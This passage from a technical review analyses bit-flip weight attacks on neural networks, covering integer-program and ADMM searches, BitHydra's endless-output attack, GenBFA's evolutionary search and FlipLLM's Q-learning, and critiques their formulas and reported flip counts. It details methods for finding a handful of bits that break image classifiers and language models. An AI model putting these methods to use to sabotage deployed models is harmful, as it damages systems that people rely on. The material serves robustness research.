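Progressive Bit Search chooses each flip before searching for the next. Another approach treats every searchable bit as an unknown in one optimisation problem and chooses all the flips together. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to make a network misclassify one chosen image. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to any image containing a particular patch.

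In both papers, the goal is to change the network's answers on chosen inputs while keeping its other answers the same. A flip set that achieves this need not bring overall accuracy down to τ, so its size gives no upper bound on the fewest flips that would.

### The integer program

In this integer program, the whole-number unknowns are the bits themselves. Let b be the n original bits and b̂ the altered ones. The general form is:

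minimise λ₁·L₁(b̂) + λ₂·L₂(b̂), subject to b̂ ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ and Hamming distance(b̂, b) ≤ k

L₁ measures how far the chosen inputs are from being classified as the attacker wants. L₂ protects the other inputs by penalizing flips that worsen the network's predictions on ordinary images. It is the cross-entropy loss on a small set of these images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two losses, and k limits the number of flips.

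For a single image, the effectiveness term is:

L₁ = max(m − p_t + δ, 0) + max(p_s − m + δ, 0)

Here p_s is the score of the right class, p_t is the score of the target class, and m is the highest score that any wrong class had before the flips. Suppose the right class starts at 15, the target at 8 and another class at 9, with a margin δ of 3. L₁ reaches zero only when the target's score is at least 12 and the right class's score is at most 6. The network would already choose the target if it scored 12 and the right class scored 11, so bringing L₁ to zero requires a larger change in the scores than misclassification does.

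To search for a failure in terms of τ, we would drop L₂, which works against that aim, and let L₁ cover the whole evaluation set:

minimise Σᵢ max(right-class scoreᵢ − highest wrong-class scoreᵢ + δ, 0), with the same constraints on b̂

We would then measure accuracy, accept the flips if accuracy is at most τ, and try again with a smaller k. We can't optimise accuracy directly because it changes in jumps, which leaves an optimiser no slope to follow. The sum's advantage over the loss in Progressive Bit Search is that once the network misclassifies an example by the margin δ, making that example more wrong doesn't improve the sum.

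### Replacing the bits with a box and a sphere

Gradient methods need unknowns that vary continuously, so they can't be applied directly to bits. *ℓp-Box ADMM* (Wu and Ghanem, 2016) replaces the condition that every unknown is 0 or 1 with two continuous conditions. The vector of n unknowns must lie in the unit box, where every entry is between 0 and 1, and on the sphere with centre (½, …, ½) and radius √n/2.

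Only binary vectors lie both in the box and on the sphere. In the box, each entry differs from ½ by at most ½, so the squared distance from the centre is at most n/4. On the sphere, this distance is equal to n/4, which is possible in the box only if every entry is 0 or 1.

With two bits, the box is a square and the sphere is a circle of radius 0.707 with the same center. The circle meets the square only at its four corners, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The flip limit also has a continuous form, because the squared distance between two binary vectors equals the number of positions at which they differ. If the original bits are (0, 0) and k is 1, the limit rules out (1, 1), whose squared distance from (0, 0) is 2.

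### Pulling the copies together

It is easy to find the nearest point in the box or the nearest point on the sphere, but hard to satisfy both conditions while also lowering the loss. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) gives each condition its own copy of the unknowns. One copy, u₁, always stays in the box, and another, u₂, always stays on the sphere. The main vector b̂ is free to lower the loss but pays a penalty for differing from the copies. For the box, the penalty is:

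z₁·(b̂ − u₁) + (ρ₁/2)·‖b̂ − u₁‖²

The sphere has a penalty of the same form, and so does the flip limit, which Bai and colleagues write as an equation, ‖b̂ − b‖² + u₃ = k, where u₃ is the unused part of the budget. Each round then has three steps:

1. Move u₁ to the nearest point in the box and u₂ to the nearest point on the sphere, after shifting b̂ by z/ρ, and update u₃.
2. Take five gradient steps on b̂ to lower the loss plus the penalties.
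3. Add ρ₁(b̂ − u₁) to z₁, and do the same for the other conditions, so that a gap that persists from round to round pulls harder.

Suppose b̂ is (0.9, 0.3) in the two-bit case and every z is zero. This point is already in the square, so u₁ is also (0.9, 0.3). The nearest point on the circle, u₂, is (1.13, 0.18). If we ignore the loss and weight u₁ and u₂ equally, b̂ moves to their midpoint, (1.02, 0.24). Repeating this leads to the corner (1, 0), which flips the first bit if the original bits were (0, 0).

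The search starts from the original bits, which already satisfy every condition. The penalty weights begin at 0.0001 or less and grow by 1% a round, so at first the loss dominates and b̂ moves away from its starting corner. Later the penalties force it back to a corner, ideally a different one. In two runs that Bai and colleagues plot, the gaps to the box and sphere grow and then shrink almost to zero, while the loss falls and then rises slightly as the bits become binary.

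A run stops after 2,000 rounds, or earlier if the squared gaps to u₁ and u₂ are both at most 0.0001. Rounding each entry to 0 or 1 then gives the flips. This rounding can still affect the result, because in a search over 8,192 bits, a vector can meet that tolerance with three entries at exactly ½.

### Why the answer may not be the best one

The box and the sphere reproduce the binary condition exactly, so the continuous problem has the same best solution as the integer program, and finding it is just as hard. The sphere makes the problem non-convex. The point halfway between two allowed points is usually not allowed, and a method that moves downhill can settle on a poor solution.

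Wu and Ghanem state that their method doesn't guarantee a global solution. For quadratic objectives, they prove that it approaches binary points that satisfy the KKT conditions, the standard first-order test for a constrained optimum, but only under assumptions they can't always ensure. In this problem, the allowed points are isolated corners, so every corner within the flip limit passes the test, including the original bits with no flips. Bai and colleagues don't have even this guarantee, because they update b̂ with a few gradient steps instead of solving for it exactly.

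The method can get stuck, as it does on the earlier network with the hidden neuron. All the slopes are zero at the original bits, so b̂ never moves and the search returns no flips, even though flipping a certain pair of bits would damage the network.

In practice the method can come close to the optimum. Wu and Ghanem tested it on an image-segmentation problem that another algorithm solves exactly. For images of 5,000 to 500,000 pixels, its average result was within 0.8% of the optimum. But that objective was quadratic and unusually well behaved. Flip sets can also be so small that one unnecessary flip is a large error. Flipping five bits when four would be enough is an error of 25%.

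A run that fails at a given k therefore doesn't prove that k flips are too few, though a complete solver can prove this for small networks.

### Which bits the search covers

To misclassify one image, Bai and colleagues search only the last-layer weights that feed the correct class and the target class. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 inputs, so with 8-bit weights the search covers 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192 of the network's 93 million weight bits. The patch attack searches the whole last layer, about 4.1 million bits.

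With this restriction, the search needs much less computation and memory. When only the last layer changes, the signals entering it stay the same, so for the single-image attack the program computes them once and reuses them in every round. A search of all layers would need a full forward and backward pass for each of up to 10,000 gradient steps. It would also have to store five numbers for every bit (b̂, u₁, u₂, z₁ and z₂). For a language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, that would take about 1.3 terabytes at four bytes per number.

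It also makes the single-image problem easy if we leave out the protection of other images, because each flip changes one class's score by a fixed amount, whatever other bits flip. For each possible number of flips in the target class's weights, we take the strongest ones, then add the strongest flips in the correct class's weights until the target wins. The smallest total is the exact minimum for those weights. The difficulty comes from protecting the other images. Comparing this minimum with the published counts would show how many extra flips that protection requires.

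For the accuracy problem, the last layer may be a poor place to search, since greedy flips confined to it did little damage to VGG16.

### Flips, success rates and running times

Bai and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, one at a time. The table compares the integer program with two earlier methods, T-BFA and GDA. T-BFA is a targeted greedy search by Rakin and colleagues. GDA changes weights by gradient descent and then discards the less important changes. Each cell gives the average number of flips and the share of images that the network classified as the target class after the attack.

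| Network, 8-bit weights | Integer program | T-BFA | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.57; 100% | 9.91; 98.7% | 26.83; 99.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.40; 100% | 14.53; 96.7% | 21.54; 100% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.37; 100% | 24.57; 79.3% | 18.54; 100% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 69.89; 100% | 363.78; 84.5% | 197.05; 100% |

The integer program used the fewest flips in every case. The comparison with T-BFA favors it, though, because T-BFA tries to misclassify every image of one class, which is harder than misclassifying one image. The integer program preserved accuracy on other images well on ImageNet, where ResNet-18's accuracy fell only from 69.50% to 69.41%. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 lost about four percentage points and VGG-16 about seven.

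The integer program was slower than T-BFA and GDA. With the 8-bit ResNets, it took an average of 113 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 223 seconds on ImageNet. T-BFA took 35 and 19 seconds, and GDA took 0.7 and 62 seconds.

The flip counts depend heavily on how the program chose k. For ResNets, it began with k = 5, tried up to eight values of the balance constant, and doubled k only if all of them failed. It never tried a lower k after a success. On the 4-bit ResNet-20, the reported average is 5.25 flips with a standard deviation of 1.09. A mix of 950 attacks with five flips and 50 with ten would produce exactly these figures. If that is what happened, the average mainly reflects the starting value of k, and many of the attacked images might need four flips or fewer. Bai and colleagues suggest using their method to compare the robustness of different models. For that comparison, the program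 would have to lower k as well as raise it, one flip at a time.

### When a trigger replaces the flips

The patch attack optimises the patch's pixels together with the bits. Because the pixels vary continuously, this is a mixed-integer program. On ResNet-18, an average of 3.4 flips made the network classify 95.6% of patched ImageNet test images as the target class. TBT, an earlier method that designs the patch first and then looks for bits to flip, needed 605 flips to reach 95.0%.

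Such a low count is weak evidence about the weights, because the patch causes much of the misclassification. Bai and colleagues varied the patch size for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. The attack needed 14.9 flips on average with a patch 6 pixels wide and 4.3 with one 10 pixels wide. At 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, the average was 0.1 flips with 99.99% success, so the patch alone was usually enough. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) replaces the visible patch with faint noise and a slight warping of the image, and reports 95% success on ResNet-18 with ten flips.

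### The method on language models

*BitHydra* applies the same box, sphere and ADMM updates to ten language models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. The attack is meant to keep answers from ending, so the loss is the probability of the token that ends an answer. The search covers only the row of output weights that produces that token's score. In Mistral-7B, this row has 4,096 weights, or 32,768 bits.

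In each of the ten models, one to four flips were enough to make the output run to the limit of 2,048 tokens on 90% to 100% of 100 test prompts. The search took about two hours per flip on one graphics processor. Four models needed only one flip, the minimum for this kind of failure. For Mistral-7B the search found two flips. Testing each flip in the row on its own could settle whether one is enough, but at a minute per test this would take about 23 days on one processor.

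*BitHydra* runs a greedy search that uses ADMM's relaxed solution as a proxy for ranking bits. The relaxed solution can't usually serve as the final set of flips because it changes far more bits than the budget allows. This happens partly because a squared distance penalizes small changes lightly, so moving 100 bits by 0.1 each counts as one flip. The program instead scores each bit by multiplying its change by its place value, tests the top candidates by measuring the length of the answers, and keeps the best flip. It then reduces the budget by one and solves the relaxed problem again.

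*BitHydra* compares this with a baseline that picks the weights with the largest gradients. On nine models, the baseline needed 3 to 26 flips and the full method 1 to 4. *BitHydra* concludes that global discrete optimisation is essential, but the full method also tests its candidates on the model, while the baseline appears to rely on gradients alone. Applying the same tests to candidates ranked by gradient would show how much ADMM contributes. Removing one constraint at a time gives some evidence that the relaxation helps. Without the box constraint, the share of prompts reaching the limit fell from 99% to 61% on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, but it didn't change on Llama-3-8B or a small Qwen model.

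*BitHydra* doesn't use the integer program to reduce a language model's accuracy. *TFL*, whose goals are closer to those of Bai and colleagues, selects bits with an impact score instead of an integer program.

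## Evolutionary search on a language model: GenBFA

Das and colleagues found three bit flips that reduce the MMLU score of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, from 67.3% to 0%. They posted the result in November 2024, and a journal published it in 2025. Their framework, AttentionBreaker, first uses an easily computed score and some trial flips to narrow the weights to 5,872 candidates that break the model when flipped together. An evolutionary algorithm called GenBFA then looks for a much smaller group of candidates that still breaks it. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of possible solutions, recombine the better ones with random changes, and repeat.

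### The mixed score

AttentionBreaker gives every weight in a layer the score

S = α·|∇W_N| + (1 − α)·|W_N|

where |W_N| is the size of the weight and |∇W_N| is the size of the loss's slope for that weight. Both are rescaled so that the smallest value in the layer becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Das and colleagues set α to 0.5. Suppose sizes in a layer run from 0 to 0.5 and slopes from 0 to 0.2. A weight of 0.4 with a slope of 0.02 scores (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45, and a weight of 0.1 with a slope of 0.1 scores (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35.

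Das and colleagues include size because a flip in a large floating-point weight can change it enormously. They include the slope because a small weight can also strongly affect the loss, and they expect the slope to matter more at low precision, where no flip can move a weight very far.

The argument for size doesn't carry over directly to 8-bit integers, where flipping b₇ changes every weight by the same 128 steps. Size could still help if each channel has its own scale, since channels with large weights then have large steps. But it also favours flips that shrink large weights over flips that enlarge small ones. Flipping b₇ turns a weight of 127 into −1, which nearly deletes it, and turns a weight of 0 into −128, which creates a large weight. The score ranks the first flip far above the second unless the second weight has a much steeper slope. The score also ignores the sign of the slope,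 which Progressive Bit Search uses to rule out flips that should lower the loss.

When Das and colleagues varied α, the loss rose fastest at 0.5, closely followed by 0 and 0.75. They then ran the whole search without gradients, by setting α to 0, and found exactly the same weights and bits, so weight size alone was enough for this model. The rescaling may explain why, because if one gradient in a layer is far larger than the rest, the others all end up near 0 and the ranking depends on weight size.

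### From 8 billion weights to 5,872

A layer here is a single weight matrix in the model's attention or feed-forward parts. For each layer, AttentionBreaker flips the most significant bit of each of the top-scoring r per cent of weights, measures the loss and restores the weights. It then ranks the layers by loss. In the 8-bit Llama model, early layers were highly sensitive. The five most sensitive layers hold about 210 million weights, so keeping only those shrinks the search by a factor of 38.

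This ranking favours large layers, because a fixed percentage means more flips in a larger matrix. Llama-3-8B's feed-forward matrices are 14 times the size of its smallest attention matrices, so they receive 14 times as many flips. A small layer with a few very damaging bits could rank low.

AttentionBreaker next looks for the smallest group of top-scoring weights that does enough damage. In each chosen layer, it raises r until the loss reaches a cut-off, which Das and colleagues set at 7 for most models, and it keeps the layer that needs the fewest flips. For the 8-bit Llama model, this left 5,872 weights. That is 0.01% of the 58,720,256 weights in a feed-forward matrix, so the search probably settled on one of those matrices at r = 0.01%. The paper describes the group as 0.8% of the layer, but every attention and feed-forward matrix in the model is too large for that to be right.

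Das and colleagues also tested whether to spread the flips over several layers. For the same number of flips, the loss rose most when all were in the single most sensitive layer, less when they came from the top three or five, and least when they came from all layers. They therefore search only one layer. But this test used large groups of flips picked by score, and the best set of two or three flips could still combine bits from different layers.

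### How GenBFA shrinks the set

Each candidate solution in GenBFA is a subset of the 5,872 weights, and testing it means flipping the most significant bit of every weight in the subset and measuring the loss L. Its fitness is

f = sgn(L − L_th) × L / |I|

where L_th is the cut-off and |I| is the number of flips. The sign factor is +1 if the loss reaches the cut-off and −1 if it doesn't. With a cut-off of 7, some possible sets would score as follows:

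| Flips | Loss | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5,872 | 9 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 6.9 | −3.45 |

Dividing by the number of flips strongly rewards small sets. This dominates early in the search, because the number of flips can fall a thousandfold while the loss changes by a factor of two at most. Near the end, the formula can rank a larger set above a smaller one even when both pass the cut-off. For example, four flips with a loss of 12 outrank three flips with a loss of 8. Below the cut-off, more damage lowers the fitness, so a pair of flips that almost reaches the cut-off ranks below a pair that does very little damage. Ranking the sets that pass by size, and using the loss only to break ties, would match the aim of finding the fewest flips.

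The first member of the population is the full set of 5,872 weights. GenBFA makes the others by mutating copies of this set, which here means only removing weights from it. For each copy, it picks a removal rate at random, up to a maximum, and drops each weight with that probability. In their comparison of algorithms, Das and colleagues used a population of 100 and a maximum rate of 10%, so a first mutation removes at most about 590 weights.

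In every generation, GenBFA measures all the sets, carries the fittest one forward unchanged and adds a mutated copy of it. It fills the remaining places with offspring. To choose a parent, it draws two sets at random and keeps the fitter, a procedure known as tournament selection. It does this twice, then usually crosses each parent with the best set found so far. In this crossover, the offspring takes its decision on each weight, whether to include it or not, from either the parent or the best set at random. The offspring then mutate. The search stops after a fixed number of generations or after a set number without improvement. (The paper's selection formulas pick the lowest fitness, but its text calls for the highest, which is the version that makes sense.)

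Crossover can return a weight to a set that has lost it, but once every set has lost it, nothing can bring it back. The search can therefore miss the smallest set that works. Suppose one flip is enough to break the model, and so are three others together. Early on, a set can lose the single flip and still pass the cut-off because of the other three, and its fitness rises because it is smaller. If its descendants take over, the search ends with three flips instead of one.

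A simpler method, trying to leave out each of the 5,872 weights once, would take 5,872 loss measurements, roughly as many as GenBFA. Das and colleagues report that GenBFA's search levels off after 80 to 90 generations, which is 8,000 to 9,000 measurements at 100 sets per generation. They found that it converged faster than four established methods, including a simple genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, but they don't report a comparison with one-at-a-time removal.

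### Results by model and precision

All the models in the table fell to 0% accuracy after the flips. The starting accuracy is on MMLU for every model except LLaVA, which answers questions about images and was tested on VQAv2.

| Model | Weights | Flips found | Accuracy before | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 8-bit | 3 | 67.3% | 12.14 → 4.7 × 10⁵ |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 4-bit | 28 | 60.3% | 12.60 → 3.8 × 10⁴ |
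| Phi-3-mini | 8-bit | 4 | 69.7% | 11.82 → 3.7 × 10⁴ |
| Phi-3-mini | 4-bit | 9 | 66.1% | 11.94 → 3.6 × 10⁴ |
| LLaVA1.6-7B | 8-bit | 15 | 81.4% | not tested |
| LLaVA1.6-7B | 4-bit | 53 | 75.6% | not tested |
| BitNet-large | 1.58-bit | 45,811 | 22.1% | 17.21 → 5.5 × 10⁴ |

In the abstract, the 8-bit Llama model's perplexity rises from 12.6 to 4.72 × 10⁵, but in the results, 12.6 is the starting perplexity of the 4-bit version.

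The 4-bit models needed between two and nine times as many flips as the 8-bit ones. Das and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range of values, which limits the harm from each flip. That explanation is plausible, but they report only one count for each model and precision. Repeated runs of one greedy search on the same image classifier gave sets of 6 and 22 flips, so chance could produce differences of this size.

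BitNet-large, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, scored 22.1% on MMLU before the attack, below the 25% expected from guessing. If failure means scoring at or below chance, its minimum is zero flips. The 45,811 flips that make it look extremely robust measure how much damage it takes to stop the model from giving valid answers at all.

An attempt to repair the 8-bit Llama model gives a hint about how the flips damage it. Das and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged model on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction word problems. The loss fell from 9.12 to 0.27, but accuracy stayed at 0%. When they first set the flipped weights to zero and then fine-tuned, accuracy recovered to 79.1%, compared with 85.2% before the attack. Setting the weights to zero hardly helped by itself, since the loss was still 9.03 when this fine-tuning began. If the undamaged model starts from a much lower loss, losing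 these weights is about as harmful as flipping them. That would fit a score that favours the largest weights, because flipping b₇ in one of them leaves it close to zero.

### From one subject to the whole benchmark

Das and colleagues computed the search's loss on only the 152 astronomy questions in MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions. The flips it found lowered accuracy on astronomy from 72.1% to 0% and had a similar effect on the other subjects. They also ran the search on AddSub alone and tested the resulting flips on eleven tasks, ranging from grade-school maths to common-sense questions. Accuracy on these tasks was between 64% and 85.2% before the flips and 0.1% or less after them.

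Such a small sample was enough because the flips destroy the model's ability to produce language, which every task needs. Das and colleagues describe the damaged model's output as largely arbitrary strings, and *SilentStriker* (2025) says GenBFA produces gibberish that makes the attack easy to detect. The damaged model's perplexity of 472,000 is well above the 128,256 it would score by giving every token in its vocabulary equal probability, so it must be confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

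The near-zero scores also depend on how the answers are marked, since guessing would score about 50% on the two of the eleven tasks that offer only two answers. If the test compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers, accuracy might stay near or above chance after the three flips, as it did after most of Wang and colleagues' single flips in Llama-2-7B.

### What the search never tried

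The three flips prove that the minimum for this model is at most three under the marking that Das and colleagues used, but one or two flips might be enough. GenBFA may not have returned the smallest failing set it tested, since its fitness formula would rank a two-flip set with a loss of 7.5 below a three-flip set with a loss of 12.

The final search covered one weight in 10,000 within a single layer, which held less than 1% of the model's weights. It could flip only the most significant of each weight's eight bits, and it could not combine flips from different layers. The attack also excluded everything outside the attention and feed-forward matrices, such as the embeddings and normalisation parameters.

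These restrictions remove almost all the possible answers:

sets of 3 among 5,872 bits: 5,872³ / 6 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰

sets of 3 among 64 billion bits: (6.4 × 10¹⁰)³ / 6 ≈ 4.4 × 10³¹

The candidates therefore contain fewer than one in 10²¹ of the model's three-bit sets, and GenBFA tests only a few thousand sets of any size. Most of the rest are surely harmless, but the score does not guarantee which ones. The search is especially likely to miss small weights that a flip would make large, because the score tends to discard them before any test.

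Das and colleagues compare their result with random flipping. Their table lists 9.6 × 10⁸ random flips for similar damage to the 8-bit Llama model, while their text gives about 0.1% of the bits, or 6.4 × 10⁷. Either number shows that the search finds unusually damaging bits, but not how few flips would be enough.

Testing each of the 5,872 candidates alone would take fewer loss measurements than GenBFA and would show whether any one of them is enough to break the model. Testing all 17 million pairs would take about 200 days at one second each, or two days on 100 machines. If these tests found no smaller set, that would rule one out only among these candidates. It would still be worth searching outside them, because Guo and colleagues later broke several language models with one flip and found critical bits in many layers and types of parameter.

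## Reinforcement learning over sets of bits: FlipLLM

GenBFA can't restore a weight once every set in its population has lost it. FlipLLM, a search method that Khalil and Hoque published in December 2025, can put a weight back or swap it for another at any point. It treats the search as a series of decisions and uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to learn which decisions work best. Khalil and Hoque report five flips that reduce the MMLU accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B from 69.9% to 0.21%. But the algorithm they printed can't have produced this result, because its reward favours the wrong sets and it takes too few steps.

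### How Q-learning works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and each action a available there. The number estimates the reward for taking the action plus the later rewards if the program then acts as well as it can. After each action, the program receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′ and updates the entry:

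Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, a) + η·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′))

The max is the highest entry for any action in the new state. Khalil and Hoque set the learning rate η to 0.1, so each experience moves an entry a tenth of the way towards the new estimate. They set the discount γ to 0.9, so a reward that comes one step later counts 90% as much. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but one time in ten it picks an action at random to keep trying alternatives.

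Suppose flips b and c together break a model, a and b together don't, and the reward is 1/|I| for a set I that causes failure and 0 for any other. In one run, the set contains only b, and the program adds c. The reward is 0.5, and if the run ends there, the entry for adding c rises from 0 to 0.05. In a later run, the set contains a and b, and the program removes a. The reward is 0, but the set is now just b, where adding c has a value of 0.05, so the entry for removing a rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045. With enough repetition, the two entries approach 0.5 and 0.45, and the program has learned to remove a even though this brings no immediate reward.

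### States, actions and reward

In FlipLLM, the state is the current flip set. To build the starting set, FlipLLM ranks the weights in each layer by a mix of weight size and slope, much as GenBFA does. Then, one layer at a time, it flips the most significant bit of each of the top 0.1% of weights and selects the layer where accuracy falls most. The top weights in that layer form the starting set, and the search flips only their most significant bits.

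FlipLLM then changes the set with three actions. "Add" puts one more weight into the set, "remove" takes one out, and "shift" replaces one weight with another, which leaves the number of flips unchanged. After each action, FlipLLM makes all the flips in the new set, measures accuracy on 570 MMLU questions and restores the weights. The printed reward is:

r = −(1 − acc) / max(1, |I|)

Remove and shift can repair choices that a greedy search can't undo. In the earlier case with 14 examples in two rows of seven, greedy search ended with three column flips where two row flips would have been enough. One shift can replace the smallest column flip with the flip that breaks the top row, and a second can replace the middle column flip with the one that breaks the bottom row. The remaining column flip is then unnecessary and can be removed.

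After the first shift, though, only 13 of the 14 examples are broken, so a search that accepts only immediate improvements would reject that shift. Besides having the extra actions, the search must therefore sometimes accept a worse set on the way to a better one. Q-learning can do this when it chooses a move at random or has learned that the move leads to a better set later.

### Flips and running times on four models

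Khalil and Hoque tested three language models and LLaVA 1.6, all with 8-bit weights. In the table, the main test is MMLU and the harder test is MMLU-Pro, except for LLaVA, where they are VQAv2 and TextVQA.

| Model | Flips | Main test | Harder test | FlipLLM | GenBFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5 | 69.9% → 0.21% | 45.1% → 0.15% | 18 hours | 43 hours |
| DeepSeek-V2 7B | 6 | 71.3% → 0.19% | 48.2% → 0.16% | 26 hours | 42 hours |
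| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 30.5% → 0.35% | 26.8% → 0.25% | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7 | 78.2% → 0.5% | 62.5% → 0.3% | 22 hours | 48 hours |

It is unclear which model "DeepSeek-V2 7B" refers to, since DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 with 236 billion weights and a Lite version with 16 billion. Like Guo and colleagues, Khalil and Hoque wrongly describe a score close to zero as near random chance.

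FlipLLM was faster than GenBFA on every model, but it didn't find smaller sets. Khalil and Hoque ran GenBFA themselves and list 5, 6, 5 and 7 flips for both methods. They timed how long each method took to reach a failing set of the same size, so the equal counts are weak evidence about which method finds smaller sets. However, the counts contradict their statement that FlipLLM needs fewer bits than existing methods.

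Das and colleagues found three flips for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, but that is an earlier model, so their result doesn't confirm or contradict the five flips here. The comparison is closer for LLaVA 1.6, where they needed 15 flips with 8-bit weights. The seven flips here would cut that upper bound by about half if both teams tested the same version, although the starting VQAv2 scores differ by about three points.

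Khalil and Hoque also tried choosing bits by gradient, which they describe as the core method of *DeepHammer*. It took 850 flips to lower LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy to 0.95%, and LLaVA's was still 75.1% after 1,150. These counts seem too high for a well-run greedy search, since Guo and colleagues used one to break Qwen-1.8B with only 13 flips. Flipping 10,000 random most significant bits in the chosen layer left LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy at 67.5%.

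### Q-learning against simpler searches

To measure how much Q-learning contributes, Khalil and Hoque replaced it with two simpler methods on LLaMA 3.1 8B. Random search chose actions without learning, and greedy selection always took the action with the highest immediate reward.

| Method | Flips | Final accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 47 | 12.3% | 8.5 hours |
| Greedy selection | 15 | 2.8% | 12 hours |
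| Q-learning | 5 | 0.21% | 18 hours |

Q-learning found the smallest set and did the most damage, but it had the most time. A fair test would give all three methods 18 hours and compare the smallest sets they find at the same threshold. If τ is 25%, random search had already passed it, so some of its 47 flips may have been unnecessary.

The starting set also matters a lot. Khalil and Hoque estimate that a search starting from randomly chosen weights would end with about 500 flips after the usual 50 generations, or rounds, and would need about 1,000 generations to match the normal result. Cutting the normal search to 10 generations gave an average of 60.2 flips, while running it for more than 50 generations reduced the count by less than 0.3 flips.

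Ranking the starting weights by size alone led to an average of 7.1 flips, ranking them by slope alone led to 6.4, and an equal mix of the two led to 5.0. GenBFA, by contrast, found the same bits with and without slopes.

### A flat start and a sudden collapse

When Khalil and Hoque added the chosen flips one by one, accuracy collapsed only at the fourth or fifth flip. If the damage to LLaMA 3.1 8B were spread evenly, each of the five flips would lower accuracy by about 14 points, but the first two lowered it by much less.

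Khalil and Hoque describe the flips as synergistic, meaning that they do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. The curve fits this but doesn't prove it, because one of the later flips might be enough by itself and the first two might do almost nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that methods that choose bits to flip together don't measure the effect of any single bit in the set.

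Testing every non-empty combination of the five flips would show whether all five are needed, and would take only 31 runs of MMLU. If one flip or a pair caused failure, the upper bound would drop. If no combination of four or fewer did, the set would be irreducible and the flips would depend on one another.

Even then, the interaction might exist only in the accuracy score. Each flip could add a similar disturbance to the model's internal signals, and the answers could change only when the total passes some limit. Measuring the loss after each flip would help distinguish this from flips that amplify one another. Either way, the flat start may be why greedy selection did worse here.

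### The printed reward favours the wrong sets

Q-learning looks for the highest reward, but the printed reward is highest when the flips do no damage. Here is the arithmetic for LLaMA 3.1 8B, with the same formula without its minus sign in the last column:

| Flip set | Accuracy | Printed reward | Without the minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 flips | 0% | −0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 harmless flips | 69.9% | −0.060 | 0.060 |
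| 5 damaging flips | 0.21% | −0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 harmless flip | 69.9% | −0.301 | 0.301 |

Under the printed formula, five harmless flips score better than five damaging ones, and 8,000 flips score better than either. The formula therefore provides almost no incentive to shrink the starting set.

Deleting the minus sign, which looks like a misprint, doesn't repair the formula. One harmless flip then scores 0.301, while the failing set of five scores only 0.200. The formula divides 1 − acc by the size of the set, and 1 − acc is already 0.301 for the undamaged model, which gets 30.1% of the questions wrong.

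Counting only the accuracy lost to the flips would fix this fault, but the reward could still favor a smaller set of flips that doesn't break the model. The five damaging flips would score 0.697 / 5 = 0.139, so a single flip that lowered accuracy by 15 points would score higher, even though the model would be far from failing. The reward has no failure threshold, whereas GenBFA's fitness formula at least changes sign at a cut-off. Khalil and Hoque present the simplicity of their reward as an advantage because it leaves no weighting parameters to tune.

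In the paper's plot of the learning process, the reward falls as the set shrinks towards five flips. The value of the printed formula also falls, from −0.0001 to −0.200, so the program may have minimized this value. The update rule would then need a minimum where the paper prints a maximum. But one harmless flip gives an even lower value, −0.301, so the program must also have contained something that kept it from settling there, such as a condition on accuracy.

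### Too few steps and too many states

The printed algorithm takes one action per generation and stops after 50 generations. Each action removes at most one flip, so 50 actions can reduce 8,000 flips to 7,950 at best. Reaching five flips would take at least 7,995 actions. The result for 10 generations, about 60 flips, is impossible for the same reason.

A "generation" is probably an episode, meaning a run of many actions. The paper calls it an episode when discussing larger models, and the running time also suggests this. If each generation were a single test, 50 tests in 18 hours would allow almost 22 minutes per test, which seems far too long for 570 multiple-choice questions.

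A companion paper, *RIFT* (Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque, 2025), uses the same reward but starts every episode from an empty set and takes many actions in each, so five additions are enough to reach a set of five. Both papers report the same averages for the test of the mixed score (7.1, 6.4 and 5.0 flips), so they may describe the same experiments, even though FlipLLM's search starts from a full set.

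Longer episodes would solve the problem with the number of steps, but the table would still have too many states to explore, which is a deeper problem. The standard guarantee that Q-learning converges requires the program to keep trying every action in every state. With 8,000 candidates, there are 2^8000 possible flip sets, or about 10^2408, including 2.7 × 10^17 sets of exactly five flips. Khalil and Hoque nevertheless say that the number of states is manageable and that Q-learning is guaranteed to converge.

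The table also has separate entries for every set, so learning that a flip is useful in one set doesn't update the entries for a set that differs by a single bit. Most sets the program reaches will be new to it. If entries start at zero, as is common, the negative rewards make untried actions look better than tried ones, so the program keeps exploring. FlipLLM may work mainly by testing many sets and keeping a good one. If so, a simpler search with the same starting weights and time might do as well.

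### How many weights the search covers

Khalil and Hoque say the candidates are 0.1% of the model's weights and list 8,000 for LLaMA 3.1 8B. But 0.1% of 8 billion is 8 million, a thousand times as many. Every other model in their table has the same thousandfold discrepancy, down to GPT-2 Large, with 774 candidates listed for 774 million weights.

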